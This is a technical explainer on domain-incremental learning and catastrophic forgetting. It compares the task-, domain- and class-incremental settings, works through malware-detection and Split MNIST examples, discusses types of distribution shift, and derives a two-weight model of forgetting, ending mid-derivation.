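# Domain-incremental learning: catastrophic forgetting when the classes stay the same and the inputs change

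## What is domain-incremental learning, and how does it differ from task- and class-incremental learning?

Domain-incremental learning is the problem of training a classifier on a succession of data sources that share the same classes, so that it can handle inputs from all of them without being told which source an input came from. Each source, or each period of time, is called a *domain*. The problem belongs to continual learning, the part of machine learning that deals with data whose distribution changes during training. It differs from two related problems, task-incremental and class-incremental learning, in what the model receives at test time and what it has to predict. Researchers study all three because neural networks tend to lose what they learned earlier when they train on something new.

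Malware detection is an example of domain-incremental learning. An antivirus company trains a detector to classify programs as malicious or benign, first on January's programs and then on February's alone. The two classes stay the same, but the programs change as malware writers exploit new vulnerabilities and makers of ordinary software release new versions. In *On the Limitations of Continual Learning for Malware Classification*, Rahman, Wright and Coull (2022) built this kind of sequence by splitting EMBER, a public dataset that describes a million Windows programs, into monthly stages.

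The company could keep every program and retrain on all of them each month, but the collection can pass a billion over one detector's lifetime. AV-TEST, an institute that tracks malware, registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs a day. Discarding old programs carries a risk specific to security. *MADAR* (Rahman, Coull and colleagues, 2025) describes a "retrograde malware attack", in which an attacker waits until monthly updates have made a detector forget an old strain and then releases it again, perhaps with small changes. The detector's accuracy on January's programs therefore still matters in December.

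### Weights, loss and forgetting

A classifier takes an input and returns one of a fixed list of classes. The classifiers here are neural networks, which compute an answer through layers of simple arithmetic. The adjustable numbers in that arithmetic are the *weights*, and training consists in finding good values for them. The last layer has *output units*, usually one per class (the malware detector has two), and each unit produces a score. A function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities. For an input $x$ and a class $o$ with score $z_o$,

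$$p(o \mid x) = \frac{e^{z_o}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

where the sum runs over the active output units. Designers can switch some units off, which gives those classes a probability of exactly zero. That looks like a technicality, but the difference between the three kinds of learning partly comes down to it.

A network is trained on *training data*, examples with known right answers, in small batches. The *loss* on one example is $-\log p(o \mid x)$, where $o$ is the right class. It is close to zero if the network gave that class a probability near one, and very large if it gave a probability near zero. An algorithm computes the gradient of the average loss over a batch, which contains the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. A gradient step then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After thousands of these steps, the researcher measures accuracy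 on *test data*, examples not used in training.

Nothing in this procedure preserves accuracy on January's programs. If a batch holds only February's programs, the loss measures only February's errors, so a training step that reduces them can increase the errors on January's programs without raising the loss. *Catastrophic forgetting* is a sharp drop in accuracy on earlier data caused by training on later data. McCloskey and Cohen (1989) trained a network on the addition facts that involve the number one and then on those that involve two. French (1999) reports in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* that the network's correct answers on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of the new training and to none by the fifteenth. Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting of well-learned items in network models of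 human memory.

### Three mappings and two questions

The standard definitions come from van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*. They treat every example as having three parts: an input $x$, a label $y$, and a further label $c$ that identifies the distribution the example came from. They call that distribution a "context", and many papers call it a "task"; in the domain-incremental case it is simply the domain, and $c$ is the domain label. Write $\mathcal{X}$ for the set of possible inputs, $\mathcal{Y}$ for the set of answers available within one context, and $\mathcal{C}$ for the set of contexts. For the malware detector, $\mathcal{X}$ contains all program files, $\mathcal{Y}$ contains "malicious" and "benign", and $\mathcal{C}$ contains the months. The three kinds of incremental learning are then three functions that a model might have to learn:

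- task-incremental learning, $f: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{C} \to \mathcal{Y}$
- domain-incremental learning, $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$
- class-incremental learning, $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C} \times \mathcal{Y}$

The left side of the arrow shows what the model receives at test time, and the right side shows what it must return. A task-incremental model gets the input together with its context label, much as a musician who has learned the piano and then the violin always knows which one they are playing. A domain-incremental model gets only the input and returns the answer without the context. Van de Ven and his co-authors give the example of learning to drive in different kinds of weather. A class-incremental model also gets only the input, but it must return both the context and the answer within it. In practice, the pair $(c, y)$ is one entry in a longer list of classes,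 so a model that first learned cats and dogs, and later cows and horses, must be able to tell a cat from a cow.

The problem is therefore task-incremental if the model receives the context label at test time. If the model does not receive the label, the problem is class-incremental when the model must infer the label to answer, and domain-incremental when it does not have to. A model that sorts four animals must infer the label at least implicitly, since "cat" implies the first batch of animals. The malware detector can classify a program without working out which month it dates from.

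These definitions concern testing and leave open whether the context label is available during training, which varies between domain-incremental studies. In the 2022 experiments, the label was available during training, so the algorithm could tell when one domain ended and the next began, but it was not available at test time. Van de Ven and colleagues recommend that papers state whether the label is available during training, which is sensible because a method that relies on a signal at every change of domain may not work on a stream that provides none.

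The older field of domain adaptation also deals with fixed classes and changing inputs, so it is easy to confuse with domain-incremental learning. *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) explains that domain adaptation transfers knowledge to new data and measures performance only on that data, not on the old data. By that standard, a detector that works well on February's data would be a success even if it no longer worked on January's.

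### One image of a "2", three ways

The usual illustration is Split MNIST. MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers split the digits into five pairs, usually 0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on up to 8 and 9, and train a network on one pair at a time. After the last pair, they test it on all ten digits. Suppose the test image is a "2".

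| Version | What the model receives | What it must answer | Right answer | Output units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | the image and the label "second pair" | Is it a 2 or a 3? | 2 | ten, in five sets of two, with one set active |
| Domain-incremental | the image | Is it even or odd? | even | two, shared by all pairs |
| Class-incremental | the image | Which digit is it? | 2 | ten, all active |

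Every row uses the same images in the same order and the same hidden layers (two layers of 400 units each). In the task-incremental version, the label "second pair" switches off the other eight output units, so the only mistake the network can make on this 2 is to call it a 3, even if the image looks more like a 7.

In the domain version, "0" and "2" both belong to the class "even", along with 4, 6 and 8, so a network does not need to tell a 2 from an 8. But the output unit for "even" learned to respond to zeros in the first stage, and in the second it must learn to respond to twos without ceasing to respond to zeros, even though the training data no longer contains any. In the class version, "0" and "2" are separate classes with an output unit each, and every confusion between digits counts as an error, including confusion between digits that never appeared in the same stage. Whether two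 images belong to the same class thus depends on the question, so the rule "same classes means domain-incremental, new classes means class-incremental" works only after someone has fixed what the classes are. In the 2022 comparison, a network trained on the pairs in turn with no protection against forgetting ended at 84% average accuracy in the task version, 60% in the domain version and 20% in the class version, where blind guessing would give 50%, 50% and 10%.

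In those experiments, Van de Ven and colleagues paired the digits at random, with a new pairing for each run, so the two classes in the domain version were "first of its pair" and "second of its pair" rather than "even" and "odd". The first class might consist of 7, 0, 3, 4 and 9, which share no property that sets them apart from the other digits. The supplement to *Three types of incremental learning* gives an example with more natural classes, in which a model is trained on cats and chickens first, then dogs and ducks. In the task version, the model has to answer "cat or chicken?" or "dog or duck?", depending on the batch. In the class version, it has to choose among all four animals. In the domain version, it has to classify the animal as a mammal or a bird, so what it learned about cats might help with dogs.

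Van de Ven and colleagues concede that datasets made by splitting up classes are less natural as domain-incremental problems. An older test, Permuted MNIST, keeps all ten digits in every stage but scrambles the pixels in a different fixed way each time. It fits the definition because only the inputs change, but researchers have largely dropped it as too artificial. Much of the early evidence on domain-incremental learning therefore comes from artificial problems, so more realistic tests, such as monthly malware data, are useful.

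Rahman and colleagues show that malware analysis also contains all three kinds of problem in one workflow. Deciding whether a program is malicious is domain-incremental, and they model it with two output units over twelve monthly stages. Identifying a malicious program's family, meaning the group of related programs whose code it shares, is class-incremental because experts keep adding families. They model this by starting with 50 families and adding five at each of ten further stages. If another source, such as a field report, has already narrowed the program down to a particular group of families, choosing among them is task-incremental. Their data had no natural groups of this kind, so they used twenty arbitrary sets of five families. The task-incremental setting is often slightly contrived in this way. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* (2026) rejects it for medical diagnosis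 because nobody knows in advance which disease a patient has.

### Why one network per domain does not settle the matter

In task-incremental learning, training a separate network for each task prevents forgetting entirely, because later training never changes the earlier networks and the task label picks the right one at test time. To compare this approach fairly with others, van de Ven and colleagues divided a fixed number of weights among the tasks, which for Split MNIST meant five networks with 100 units per hidden layer instead of one with 400. Most of the more elaborate methods still did worse. However, as the number of tasks grows, either each network must shrink or the total size must increase, and nothing learned on one task can help with another. The main challenge in task-incremental learning is therefore to beat separate networks by sharing knowledge between tasks.

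The same solution is not directly available in domain-incremental learning. One can still train twelve malware detectors, one per month, but a program that arrives in December carries no reliable sign of which detector to use. Choosing one requires a component that learns to predict the domain from the input, a mapping $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{C}$. As the supplement points out, learning this mapping is itself a class-incremental problem, with the domains as the classes. This approach therefore requires solving the hardest of the three kinds of problem.

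A sound-recognition contest shows how much a system's score can drop when it has to guess the domain. Casciotti, Mulimani and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-Agnostic Incremental Learning for Sound Classification. A DCASE 2026 Challenge task*, asked 21 teams to build systems that learn the same ten sounds, such as barking, footsteps and a crying baby, in three acoustic domains in turn. Their own baseline system shared most of its weights across domains but kept a separate set of normalisation layers, which rescale the signals inside the network, for each domain. At test time it ran each recording through every domain's layers and kept the output whose probabilities were least spread out, on the theory that the matching layers would give the most confident output. Its score averaged 52.5% on the two domains in the development data, and 63.8% when the researchers supplied the correct domain.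 Guessing the domain therefore lowered the score by more than eleven points, although the layers for each domain were intact throughout.

*Remembering by Reconstructing* (Swinnen and Tuytelaars, 2026) describes the same difficulty for large pretrained networks, where the separate parts are small add-on modules. A task label shows which module to switch on. When there is no label, the modules must either be merged, which can bring forgetting back, or selected based on the input, which may pick the wrong ones.

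A domain-incremental model can misidentify the domain and still answer correctly. For example, it can run a March program through its February detector and correctly label it malicious. In class-incremental learning, the context is part of the answer, so a model that gets the context wrong also gets the answer wrong. A domain-incremental model can also learn one function that works across all domains, without identifying the domain. Van de Ven et al. doubt that identifying the domain first is always the efficient approach. The contest doesn't settle the question, because 20 of the 21 teams used some kind of domain-specific component.

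### Where the terms come from

Before 2018, researchers mostly sorted experiments by the shape of the output layer. A "multi-headed" network had separate output units for each task and needed the task label to choose among them, while a "single-headed" network used one set throughout. Van de Ven and Tolias introduced the three-way scheme in a September 2018 preprint, *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning*. They wanted to explain why published results seemed to contradict each other, and pointed to a paper that reported a large improvement over rival methods when only its own method received the task label at test time.

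Hsu and colleagues independently arrived at almost the same categories that year, calling them incremental task, domain and class learning. They defined the categories by comparing distributions. In incremental domain learning, the inputs change while the set of labels and the proportion of each label stay the same. The 2022 definition does not require the proportions to stay the same, and in a real stream of programs they may change.

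Van de Ven and Tolias's *Three scenarios for continual learning*, a fuller preprint, followed in April 2019. It explains two problems with classifying experiments as single-headed or multi-headed. A network can use the task label somewhere other than its output layer, so the layout of that layer does not show whether the label is available during testing. "Single-headed" also covers both domain-incremental and class-incremental learning, which differ greatly in difficulty. This version covered only sequences with clear boundaries between tasks, and van de Ven and Tolias warned that the scheme does not apply when one task changes gradually into the next.

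The 2022 paper withdrew that restriction. By defining the three kinds through the mappings above, it separated what a model must learn from how its data arrive. Each example may come from any mixture of domains, with probabilities that drift over time, and the target is still $f: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}$ if the domain is neither given nor asked for. This suits malware, where nothing marks the end of a month and the researchers chose the monthly stages themselves. The paper also replaced "task" with "context", because "task" had acquired too many meanings. Not everyone adopted the change, and van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, still distinguished "task-based" learning, in which data arrive in separate blocks, from "task-incremental" learning, in which the model receives the task label at test time.

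The term "domain-incremental" is also used a little loosely. Casciotti and colleagues divide it into a "domain-agnostic" kind, which is the one defined here, and a "domain-aware" kind, in which the model receives the domain label at test time. By the 2022 definitions, the domain-aware kind is task-incremental learning, so its accuracy figures should be compared with the 63.8%, not the 52.5%.

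## What exactly changes from one domain to the next?

Most of machine learning assumes that every example, in training and in later use, comes from one fixed probability distribution. Write $p(x, y)$ for this *joint distribution*, the probability of seeing input $x$ together with label $y$. Sodhani, Faramarzi and colleagues (2022), in *An Introduction to Lifelong Supervised Learning*, give the usual formulation: the examples are independent draws from a fixed $p(x, y)$, and the best classifier is the function $f$ with the lowest expected loss,

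$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim p}\,[L(f(x), y)].$$

Nobody knows $p$, so the classifier learns from examples, in the hope that they are a fair sample of what it will meet later.

Domain-incremental learning drops the assumption that all the data come from a single distribution. Each domain $t$ has its own joint distribution, $p(x, y \mid t)$, and the classifier should have a low expected loss averaged over all the domains so far. For example, February's programs are a fair sample of February's distribution but not of January's. Within a domain, training and test examples are still normally assumed to share a distribution, as in *A Comprehensive Survey of Continual Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), which defines each task by its distribution.

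### Three kinds of change

A joint distribution factors in two ways:

$$p(x, y \mid t) = p(x \mid t)\,p(y \mid x, t) = p(y \mid t)\,p(x \mid y, t).$$

One can pick an input and then a label for it, or pick a class and then an input from that class. The standard vocabulary comes from asking which factor moves:

- *Covariate shift*: $p(x \mid t)$ changes and $p(y \mid x, t)$ does not. Different inputs turn up, but the right answer for any given input is the same as before.
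- *Change in class proportions*, which many papers call "label shift" or "prior shift": $p(y \mid t)$ changes and $p(x \mid y, t)$ does not. One class becomes more common, but its members look the same.
- *Concept change*: $p(y \mid x, t)$ changes, so the same input gets different labels, or the same labels in different proportions.

Suppose a malware detector's only input is whether a program is "packed", meaning compressed in a way that hides its code until it runs. Malware writers pack their programs, and so do some makers of ordinary software, so the same input can come from a malicious or a benign program. The table shows 1,000 programs from January and three hypothetical versions of February.

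| | Packed: malicious / benign | Not packed: malicious / benign | Malicious overall | Best answer if packed | Best answer if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 400 / 100 | 100 / 400 | 50% | malicious | benign |
| February, covariate shift | 640 / 160 | 40 / 160 | 68% | malicious | benign |
| February, change in class proportions | 80 / 180 | 20 / 720 | 10% | benign | benign |
| February, concept change | 400 / 100 | 300 / 200 | 70% | malicious | malicious |

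In January, the rule "packed means malicious" is right for 80% of programs. After the covariate shift, packing has become popular with everyone, but the rule is still right for 80% and remains the best one available. After the change in class proportions, the rule is again right for 80%, but calling every program benign would now be right for 90%. The concept might change because the company starts to count programs that display unwanted advertising as malicious. The January rule would then be right for 60%, while calling every program malicious would be right for 70%.

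The three kinds are less separate than the list suggests. The covariate shift in the table raised the share of malicious programs from 50% to 68% as a side effect. In the other direction, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x, t) = \frac{p(x \mid y, t)\,p(y \mid t)}{p(x \mid t)},$$

so a change in class proportions normally changes the label probabilities for a given input as well. That is why the best answer for a packed program flipped when only 80 of 260 packed programs were malicious. Lesort, Caccia and Rish (2021), in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis*, describe label shift as a change in $p(y)$ that leaves both $p(x \mid y)$ and $p(y \mid x)$ alone. Both can stay put only if the classes never overlap, so that each input settles its own label. The case they have in mind, a new class whose inputs look like nothing before, does meet that condition.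 Two kinds of program that look alike to the detector do not.

Some forms of covariate shift harm a model more than others. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "zoom-in" drift, in which inputs concentrate in a region that earlier data covered only thinly, from "expansionary" drift, in which they enter a region that earlier data did not cover at all. In a zoom-in, the old model has learned roughly where the boundary between classes runs, and the new data reveal its errors. In an expansion, the model has not learned where the boundary runs in the new region. Both kinds of drift require further training, even though the correct labels for earlier inputs have not changed.

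In *Addressing Imbalanced Domain-Incremental Learning through Dual-Balance Collaborative Experts*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) point out that most research on domain-incremental learning studies changes in the inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, and neglects changes in class proportions, $p(y)$, although real domains differ in both. Traffic signs photographed in extreme weather, for example, are much rarer than signs in normal conditions. A class that is rare in one domain may be common in the next, and training on the later domain can then improve accuracy on that class in the earlier one. Li and colleagues tracked accuracy on the first domain of DomainNet, an image dataset, while they trained on the other five. With a method that shared its trainable parts across all domains, accuracy rose on the first domain's rare classes and fell on its common ones. An average over all classes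 would hide this difference. A method with separate parts for each domain forgot less of the common classes but did not improve on the rare ones.

### An input with two right answers

An input could occur equally often in two domains but be positive 90% of the time in domain 1 and 20% of the time in domain 2. The classifier does not receive the domain label, so it must give the same answer in both.

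| Answer | Right in domain 1 | Right in domain 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| always "negative" | 10% | 80% | 45% |
| always "positive" | 90% | 20% | 55% |
| "positive" in domain 1, "negative" in domain 2 | 90% | 80% | 85% |

No method can beat 55% on this input without information about the domain, even with more data, a larger network or a perfect memory of domain 1, because the limit comes from the problem itself. With the domain label, a method can reach 85%.

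A network trained on domain 1 and then on domain 2 alone learns to answer "positive" and then switches to "negative", so its accuracy on domain 1 drops from 90% to 10%. Only part of this drop is catastrophic forgetting. A method that protected old knowledge well might bring the network back to "positive" and raise average accuracy across the two domains from 45% to 55%. The remaining 30 points, from 55% to 85%, are lost because the domains conflict, not because the network forgets. Joint training, the usual upper baseline, loses them too, since a network that sees both domains at once still has to choose one answer.

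In general, let $w_t$ be the share of the test occurrences of $x$ that come from domain $t$. The best accuracy on $x$ is

$$\max_y \sum_t w_t\,p(y \mid x, t) \ \text{ without the domain label, and } \ \sum_t w_t \max_y p(y \mid x, t) \ \text{ with it.}$$

Knowing the domain label never lowers the best achievable accuracy. It doesn't raise it either if the same answer is best for $x$ in every domain, or if $x$ occurs in only one domain, since the input then identifies the domain. Under pure covariate shift, a perfect classifier therefore gains nothing from domain labels. A bark presumably belongs to the same class in every acoustic domain, so the eleven points that the sound-recognition baseline gained from the correct domain probably reflect a weakness of the network more than a conflict in the data.

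The weight given to each domain also matters. If 80% of the test cases come from domain 2, "negative" becomes the better single answer and is right 66% of the time. Knowing the domain would raise this to 82%. Researchers usually weight all domains equally, which suits a company that cares about January's programs as much as December's. It may not suit a company whose customers rarely encounter the old programs.

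*Continual Learning without Continual Training* also states that if the label probabilities change and the domain is not recoverable from $x$, no fixed predictor $f(x)$ can stay accurate on all domains. It concludes that predictions must also depend on stored examples, but stored examples alone do not remove this limit. Once the memory stops changing, a classifier that uses it still gives one answer per input, and the stored copies of $x$ from the two domains have conflicting labels that don't show which domain a new $x$ came from. Stored examples could help if many test inputs arrived together from one domain, because the batch as a whole might resemble that domain's examples. However, the paper's model handles each test input separately.

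Real cases of concept change are easy to find where labels record opinions. *Class-Incremental Experience Replay for Continual Learning under Concept Drift* (2021) uses a recommendation system with two classes, in which a user's preferences change and some of the stored examples become wrong. In their supplement, van de Ven and colleagues associate such change with task-incremental learning, because someone often has to tell the algorithm that the relation between inputs and outputs has changed. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, where the average exceeds 55% only with the domain label.

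The standard test sequences mostly avoid conflicting labels, where the same input is labelled differently at different stages. In the most common set-up, each stage brings examples that appear in no other stage, and Bagus, Gepperth and Lesort (2022) observe in *Beyond Supervised Continual Learning* that the label of a given data point then never changes. Split MNIST with even and odd digits has the same property, since a 2 is even at every stage. Good results on such sequences are evidence only about forgetting. Bagus and colleagues also warn that algorithms may come to rely on the absence of conflicts, even if their designers never intended it.

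### What has to stay the same?

Researchers agree that the set of labels stays the same in domain-incremental learning. They disagree about what changes, and some of the disagreement seems accidental.

Hsu and colleagues use the narrowest definition, in which both the label set and the label proportions stay constant. This was possible because they built their test from MNIST, which has roughly equal numbers of each digit. The condition would exclude almost all malware cases. Even the covariate shift in the table breaks it, because the share of malicious programs rose from 50% to 68%. Holding the proportions constant also hides a common failure, since a model that has learned one domain's class proportions does no worse for it if every other domain has the same ones.

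Verma, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy-preserving continual learning methods for medical image classification*, repeat the condition and treat it as a consequence: the output space stays the same, "and hence" so does its probability distribution. This does not follow. Their own retinal scans show why. Healthy eyes make up 47% of the training images and eyes with drusen, a type of deposit under the retina, make up 8%, while the test set has 250 images of each of the four classes. The labels are identical and the proportions are very different. (Verma and colleagues ran only class-incremental experiments, so the slip does not affect their results.)

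Sodhani and colleagues write that the output distribution is the same, but their formula requires only the same set of classes. They also require each class to keep its meaning across tasks, a condition the others leave out. Read strictly, this requirement rules out most concept change. It also casts doubt on whether the randomly paired version of Split MNIST counts as domain-incremental, because the class "first of its pair" has no meaning beyond the pairing.

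Most definitions in recent papers are looser. Wang and colleagues require the same label space and different input distributions. *Language as an Anchor* (2025) requires only that all domains share the same classes, $\mathcal{C}_1 = \mathcal{C}_2 = \dots = \mathcal{C}_T$. A sequence that meets such a definition may contain any of the three kinds of change, including conflicts that no method can resolve, so a low score is hard to interpret without a comparison. Joint training estimates what one classifier can achieve without forgetting, and a model that receives the true domain label estimates how much conflict lowers the score.

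*A Unified Approach to Domain Incremental Learning with Memory* (Shi and Wang, 2023) allows the most to change between domains. In its theory, each domain $i$ has its own input distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$ and its own unknown labelling function $f_i$, which assigns 0 or 1 to every input. The goal is to find the classifier $h$ with the lowest total error over the domains seen so far, where the error in domain $i$ is the probability that $h$ and $f_i$ disagree on an input drawn from $\mathcal{D}_i$.

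Nothing here requires $f_1$ and $f_2$ to agree. If they differ on an input that occurs in both domains, any $h$ is wrong about it in one of them, so the summed error of two domains can never be lower than

$$\sum_{x:\,f_1(x) \neq f_2(x)} \min\big(p(x \mid 1),\, p(x \mid 2)\big).$$

Suppose programs of a certain description make up 10% of January's files and 6% of February's, and the company reverses its verdict on them in between. Any single classifier's two error rates then add up to at least 6%, and the best one misclassifies February's copies. An "optimal" classifier in this theory can therefore be permanently wrong about some inputs. Because each $f_i$ is deterministic, the theory cannot represent an input that is positive 90% of the time. It can represent a change in an input's label only as a switch from always positive in one domain to never positive in the other, where a single answer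 averages 50% accuracy across the two.

The term "concept drift" is also used inconsistently. Cossu and colleagues call a drift "real" when it changes the right answer for inputs already seen, which is concept change in the sense used here. Li and colleagues use "concept drift" for a change in $p(x \mid y)$, such as a difference in style between two sets of images. *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment* (Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in the same way, with the example of a class "cats" that first contains kittens and later adult cats. A picture of a kitten still shows a cat, so this is closer to covariate shift. The distinction matters in practice because the method of Ashrafee and colleagues deletes the stored examples of a drifted class as outdated and replaces them with current ones. This is sensible if kittens never appear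 again, but in domain-incremental learning the test set would still include kittens, and the model would need the deleted pictures.

### Which domains exist and when they arrive

All of this describes how domains differ from one another. It leaves open in what order they come, and whether they come one at a time. Van de Ven and colleagues keep the matters apart with two terms. The *context set* is the collection of distributions $\{\mathcal{D}_c\}$ that the data can come from. The *data stream* is the sequence of batches that the algorithm receives, and each observation in it comes from a weighted mixture of the distributions in the context set:

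$$e_t[i] \sim \sum_{c \in \mathcal{C}} p_c^{t,i}\,\mathcal{D}_c.$$

Here $e_t[i]$ is observation number $i$ in batch $t$, and $p_c^{t,i}$ is the probability that it comes from domain $c$. Each $\mathcal{D}_c$ is fixed, so observations from different times can differ in distribution only through these weights. If malware changes in a way not seen in any earlier month, the change counts as an additional domain.

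At a sharp boundary, one domain's weight drops from 1 to 0 as another's jumps from 0 to 1. The supplement by van de Ven and colleagues gives an example of a stream with gradual drift and a returning domain. Its domains are the five digit pairs of Split MNIST, and it runs for 10,000 batches of 128 images. Each pair's weight rises from 0 to 1 over 1,000 batches, stays at 1 for 1,000 and falls back to 0 over the next 1,000 as the following pair's weight rises. At batch 1,000, an image is equally likely to come from the first or second pair. The first pair starts to return at batch 8,500, and the last 500 batches contain only that pair.

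In the domain-incremental version of this stream, sequential fine-tuning ended at 74.8% average accuracy and joint training at 98.6%. With sharp boundaries and no return, fine-tuning had ended at about 60%. The blending and the return of the first pair may both have helped, but the experiment does not separate their effects. The accuracy of joint training confirms that these domains hardly conflict, since one function can serve all five. Several methods do some bookkeeping whenever a domain ends. Because this stream has no clear boundaries, van de Ven and colleagues had to either adapt those methods by declaring a new domain every 100 batches or leave them out.

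Cossu and colleagues distinguish gradual drift, where old and new data overlap for a while, from incremental drift, which passes through intermediate stages. Halfway through a gradual drift from one digit pair to the next, half the images show the old pair and half show the new one. An incremental drift from upright digits to digits rotated by 60 degrees passes through digits rotated by 30 degrees, which have a distribution of their own. For such cases, Van de Ven and colleagues allow a continuous range of domains, and the sum in the mixture formula becomes an integral.

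Lesort and colleagues model the stream with a hidden variable that indicates the current domain and keeps its value from one step to the next with probability $\alpha$. The average stay in a domain is then $1/(1-\alpha)$ steps, or 100 steps for $\alpha = 0.99$. Most test sequences have long stays and never return to an earlier domain. The absence of returns makes forgetting easy to measure, but Lesort and colleagues consider it rare in practice and advise against methods that exploit it.

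Sometimes only the order of the data changes. Cossu and colleagues call a stream "artificial" if someone reads a large stored dataset piece by piece, and "natural" if the data are generated over time, as sensor readings are. If a model forgets while training on an artificial stream, its developers can, at least in principle, shuffle the stored data. They can't do this with a natural stream such as new malware, because next year's samples aren't available for this year's training.

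New classes fit into the same scheme if the context set has more than one dimension. In another example from the supplement, one dimension is the pair a digit belongs to and the other is the angle of rotation, and each can be a different type of problem. If the model must name the digit among all ten and does not know the angle, the problem is class-incremental in the digits and domain-incremental in the rotation. Van de Ven and colleagues recommend breaking real problems down this way before choosing a method. *Continual Learning without Continual Training* gives the COVID-19 pandemic as an example. Chest X-ray models had to learn a new diagnosis while scanning protocols, patient populations and disease prevalence were changing, and a model in use gets no signal about which of these changes has happened.

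## Why does a model forget old inputs when no label has changed?

On the domain-incremental version of Split MNIST, sequential fine-tuning did much worse than joint training, even though one set of weights could handle all five digit pairs and no image changed its label. The gap has two main causes. First, a network has more weights than it needs for any one domain, so many settings of the weights fit that domain, but only some of them also fit the others. Second, training on a new domain moves the weights to a nearby setting that fits the new data but may not fit the old. A model with two weights is small enough to show this by hand.

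### Two weights and two domains

The model computes $w \cdot x = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$ and calls a program malicious if the result is positive. Each domain contains one malicious program with a target output of 1. The program is $x = (1, 3)$ in domain A and $x = (1, -1)$ in domain B. A benign program with both features reversed in sign and a target of $-1$ would put the same condition on the weights, so one program per domain is enough to represent both classes. The first feature points to malware in both domains, while the second points strongly to malware in A and mildly away from it in B. The weights $(1, 0)$ ignore the second feature and output 1 for both programs, so one model can be correct in both domains.

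Training starts at $w = (0, 0)$ and reduces the squared error on one domain until it reaches zero. For a single example the gradient is always a multiple of $x$, so the weights can move only along $x$, and they stop at the closest point that fits:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w + \frac{y - w \cdot x}{|x|^2}\,x.$$

For A, the error is 1 and $|x|^2 = 10$, which gives $w = (0.1, 0.3)$. Most of the weight goes to the second feature because it is larger, and nothing in A's data shows that it is unreliable. For B, the output is now $0.1 - 0.3 = -0.2$, which misses the target by 1.2. With $|x|^2 = 2$, the weights move by $0.6 \times (1, -1)$ to $(0.7, -0.3)$. B's output is then 1, which matches the target, but A's output is $0.7 - 0.9 = -0.2$, so the model classifies A's malicious program as benign.

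The weights have nevertheless moved towards the shared solution. Their distance from $(1, 0)$ was 0.95 after A and is 0.42 after B. If training returns to A, then to B, and so on, they keep getting closer:

| Round | Weights after A | Weights after B | Output for A at the end of the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.1, 0.3) | (0.7, −0.3) | −0.2 |
| 2 | (0.82, 0.06) | (0.94, −0.06) | 0.76 |
| 3 | (0.964, 0.012) | (0.988, −0.012) | 0.952 |

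Each round divides the error on A by five, and the weights approach $(1, 0)$. There is no replay or other protection except that training returns to A, which never happens in the standard test sequences.

### The angle between two domains

How much B damages A depends on the angle $\theta$ between the two inputs. Let $w^* = (1, 0)$ be the shared solution and $v = w - w^*$ the current distance and direction from it. Fitting a domain exactly removes the part of $v$ that points along that domain's input and leaves the rest, so after A, $v_A$ is perpendicular to $x_A$, and after B, $v_B$ is perpendicular to $x_B$. The angle between the two perpendiculars is again $\theta$, hence $|v_B| = |v_A|\,|\cos\theta|$. The error on A is the size of $x_A \cdot v_B$. Since $v_B$ is perpendicular to $x_B$, its component along $x_A$ has length $|v_B|\,|\sin\theta|$, and therefore

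$$|\text{error on A}| = |x_A|\,|v_A|\,|\cos\theta \sin\theta|.$$

The first two factors depend only on A and the starting point. Here their product is 3, and $|\cos\theta\sin\theta| = 0.4$, which gives the 1.2 found above. The cosine measures how far from the shared solution the weights remain after fitting B, and the sine measures how much of that remainder affects A. The product of the cosine and sine is zero at 0 and 90 degrees and largest at 45.

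Other versions of B confirm this. All the inputs below have a first feature of 1, so the correct output is 1 and $(1, 0)$ still solves both domains. The angle is between the lines that the two inputs lie on.

| B's input | Angle to A | Weights after A, then B | Output for A | Error on A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | 0° | (0.1, 0.3) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 27° | (0.4, 0.6) | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| (1, 0.5) | 45° | (0.7, 0.6) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
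| (1, −1/3) | 90° | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, −1) | 63° | (0.7, −0.3) | −0.2 | 1.2 |
| (1, −2) | 45° | (0.4, −0.3) | −0.5 | 1.5 |

The formula predicts the size of the error but not whether the classification is wrong. An error of 1.5 leaves A's program correctly labelled in the third row and wrongly labelled in the last. When $x_A \cdot x_B$ is positive, raising the output for B also raises the output for A past its target, and A's label stays correct. When it is negative, raising the output for B lowers the output for A, which can make A's label wrong. Results about squared error, which include most of the theory below, are therefore a weaker guide to accuracy than they appear.

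Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022) proved the general version in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* Their motivating example is domain-incremental. A pedestrian detector learns in one country at a time and must still work in the earlier ones. They assume a linear model with more weights than each domain needs, training to convergence on each domain with no protection against forgetting, and a single set of weights that fits every domain perfectly. A domain with many examples covers several directions, so two domains are separated by several angles, called principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one domain and any direction in the other, the next is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already chosen, and so on. Training on the second domain causes no forgetting of the first, whatever the labels, if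 and only if every principal angle is 0 or 90 degrees.

For two domains visited in alternation, with the inputs scaled to a maximum size and $k$ counting training stages, they bound the average squared error by

$$\frac{1}{2}\max_i\,(\cos^2\theta_i)^{k-1}(1 - \cos^2\theta_i).$$

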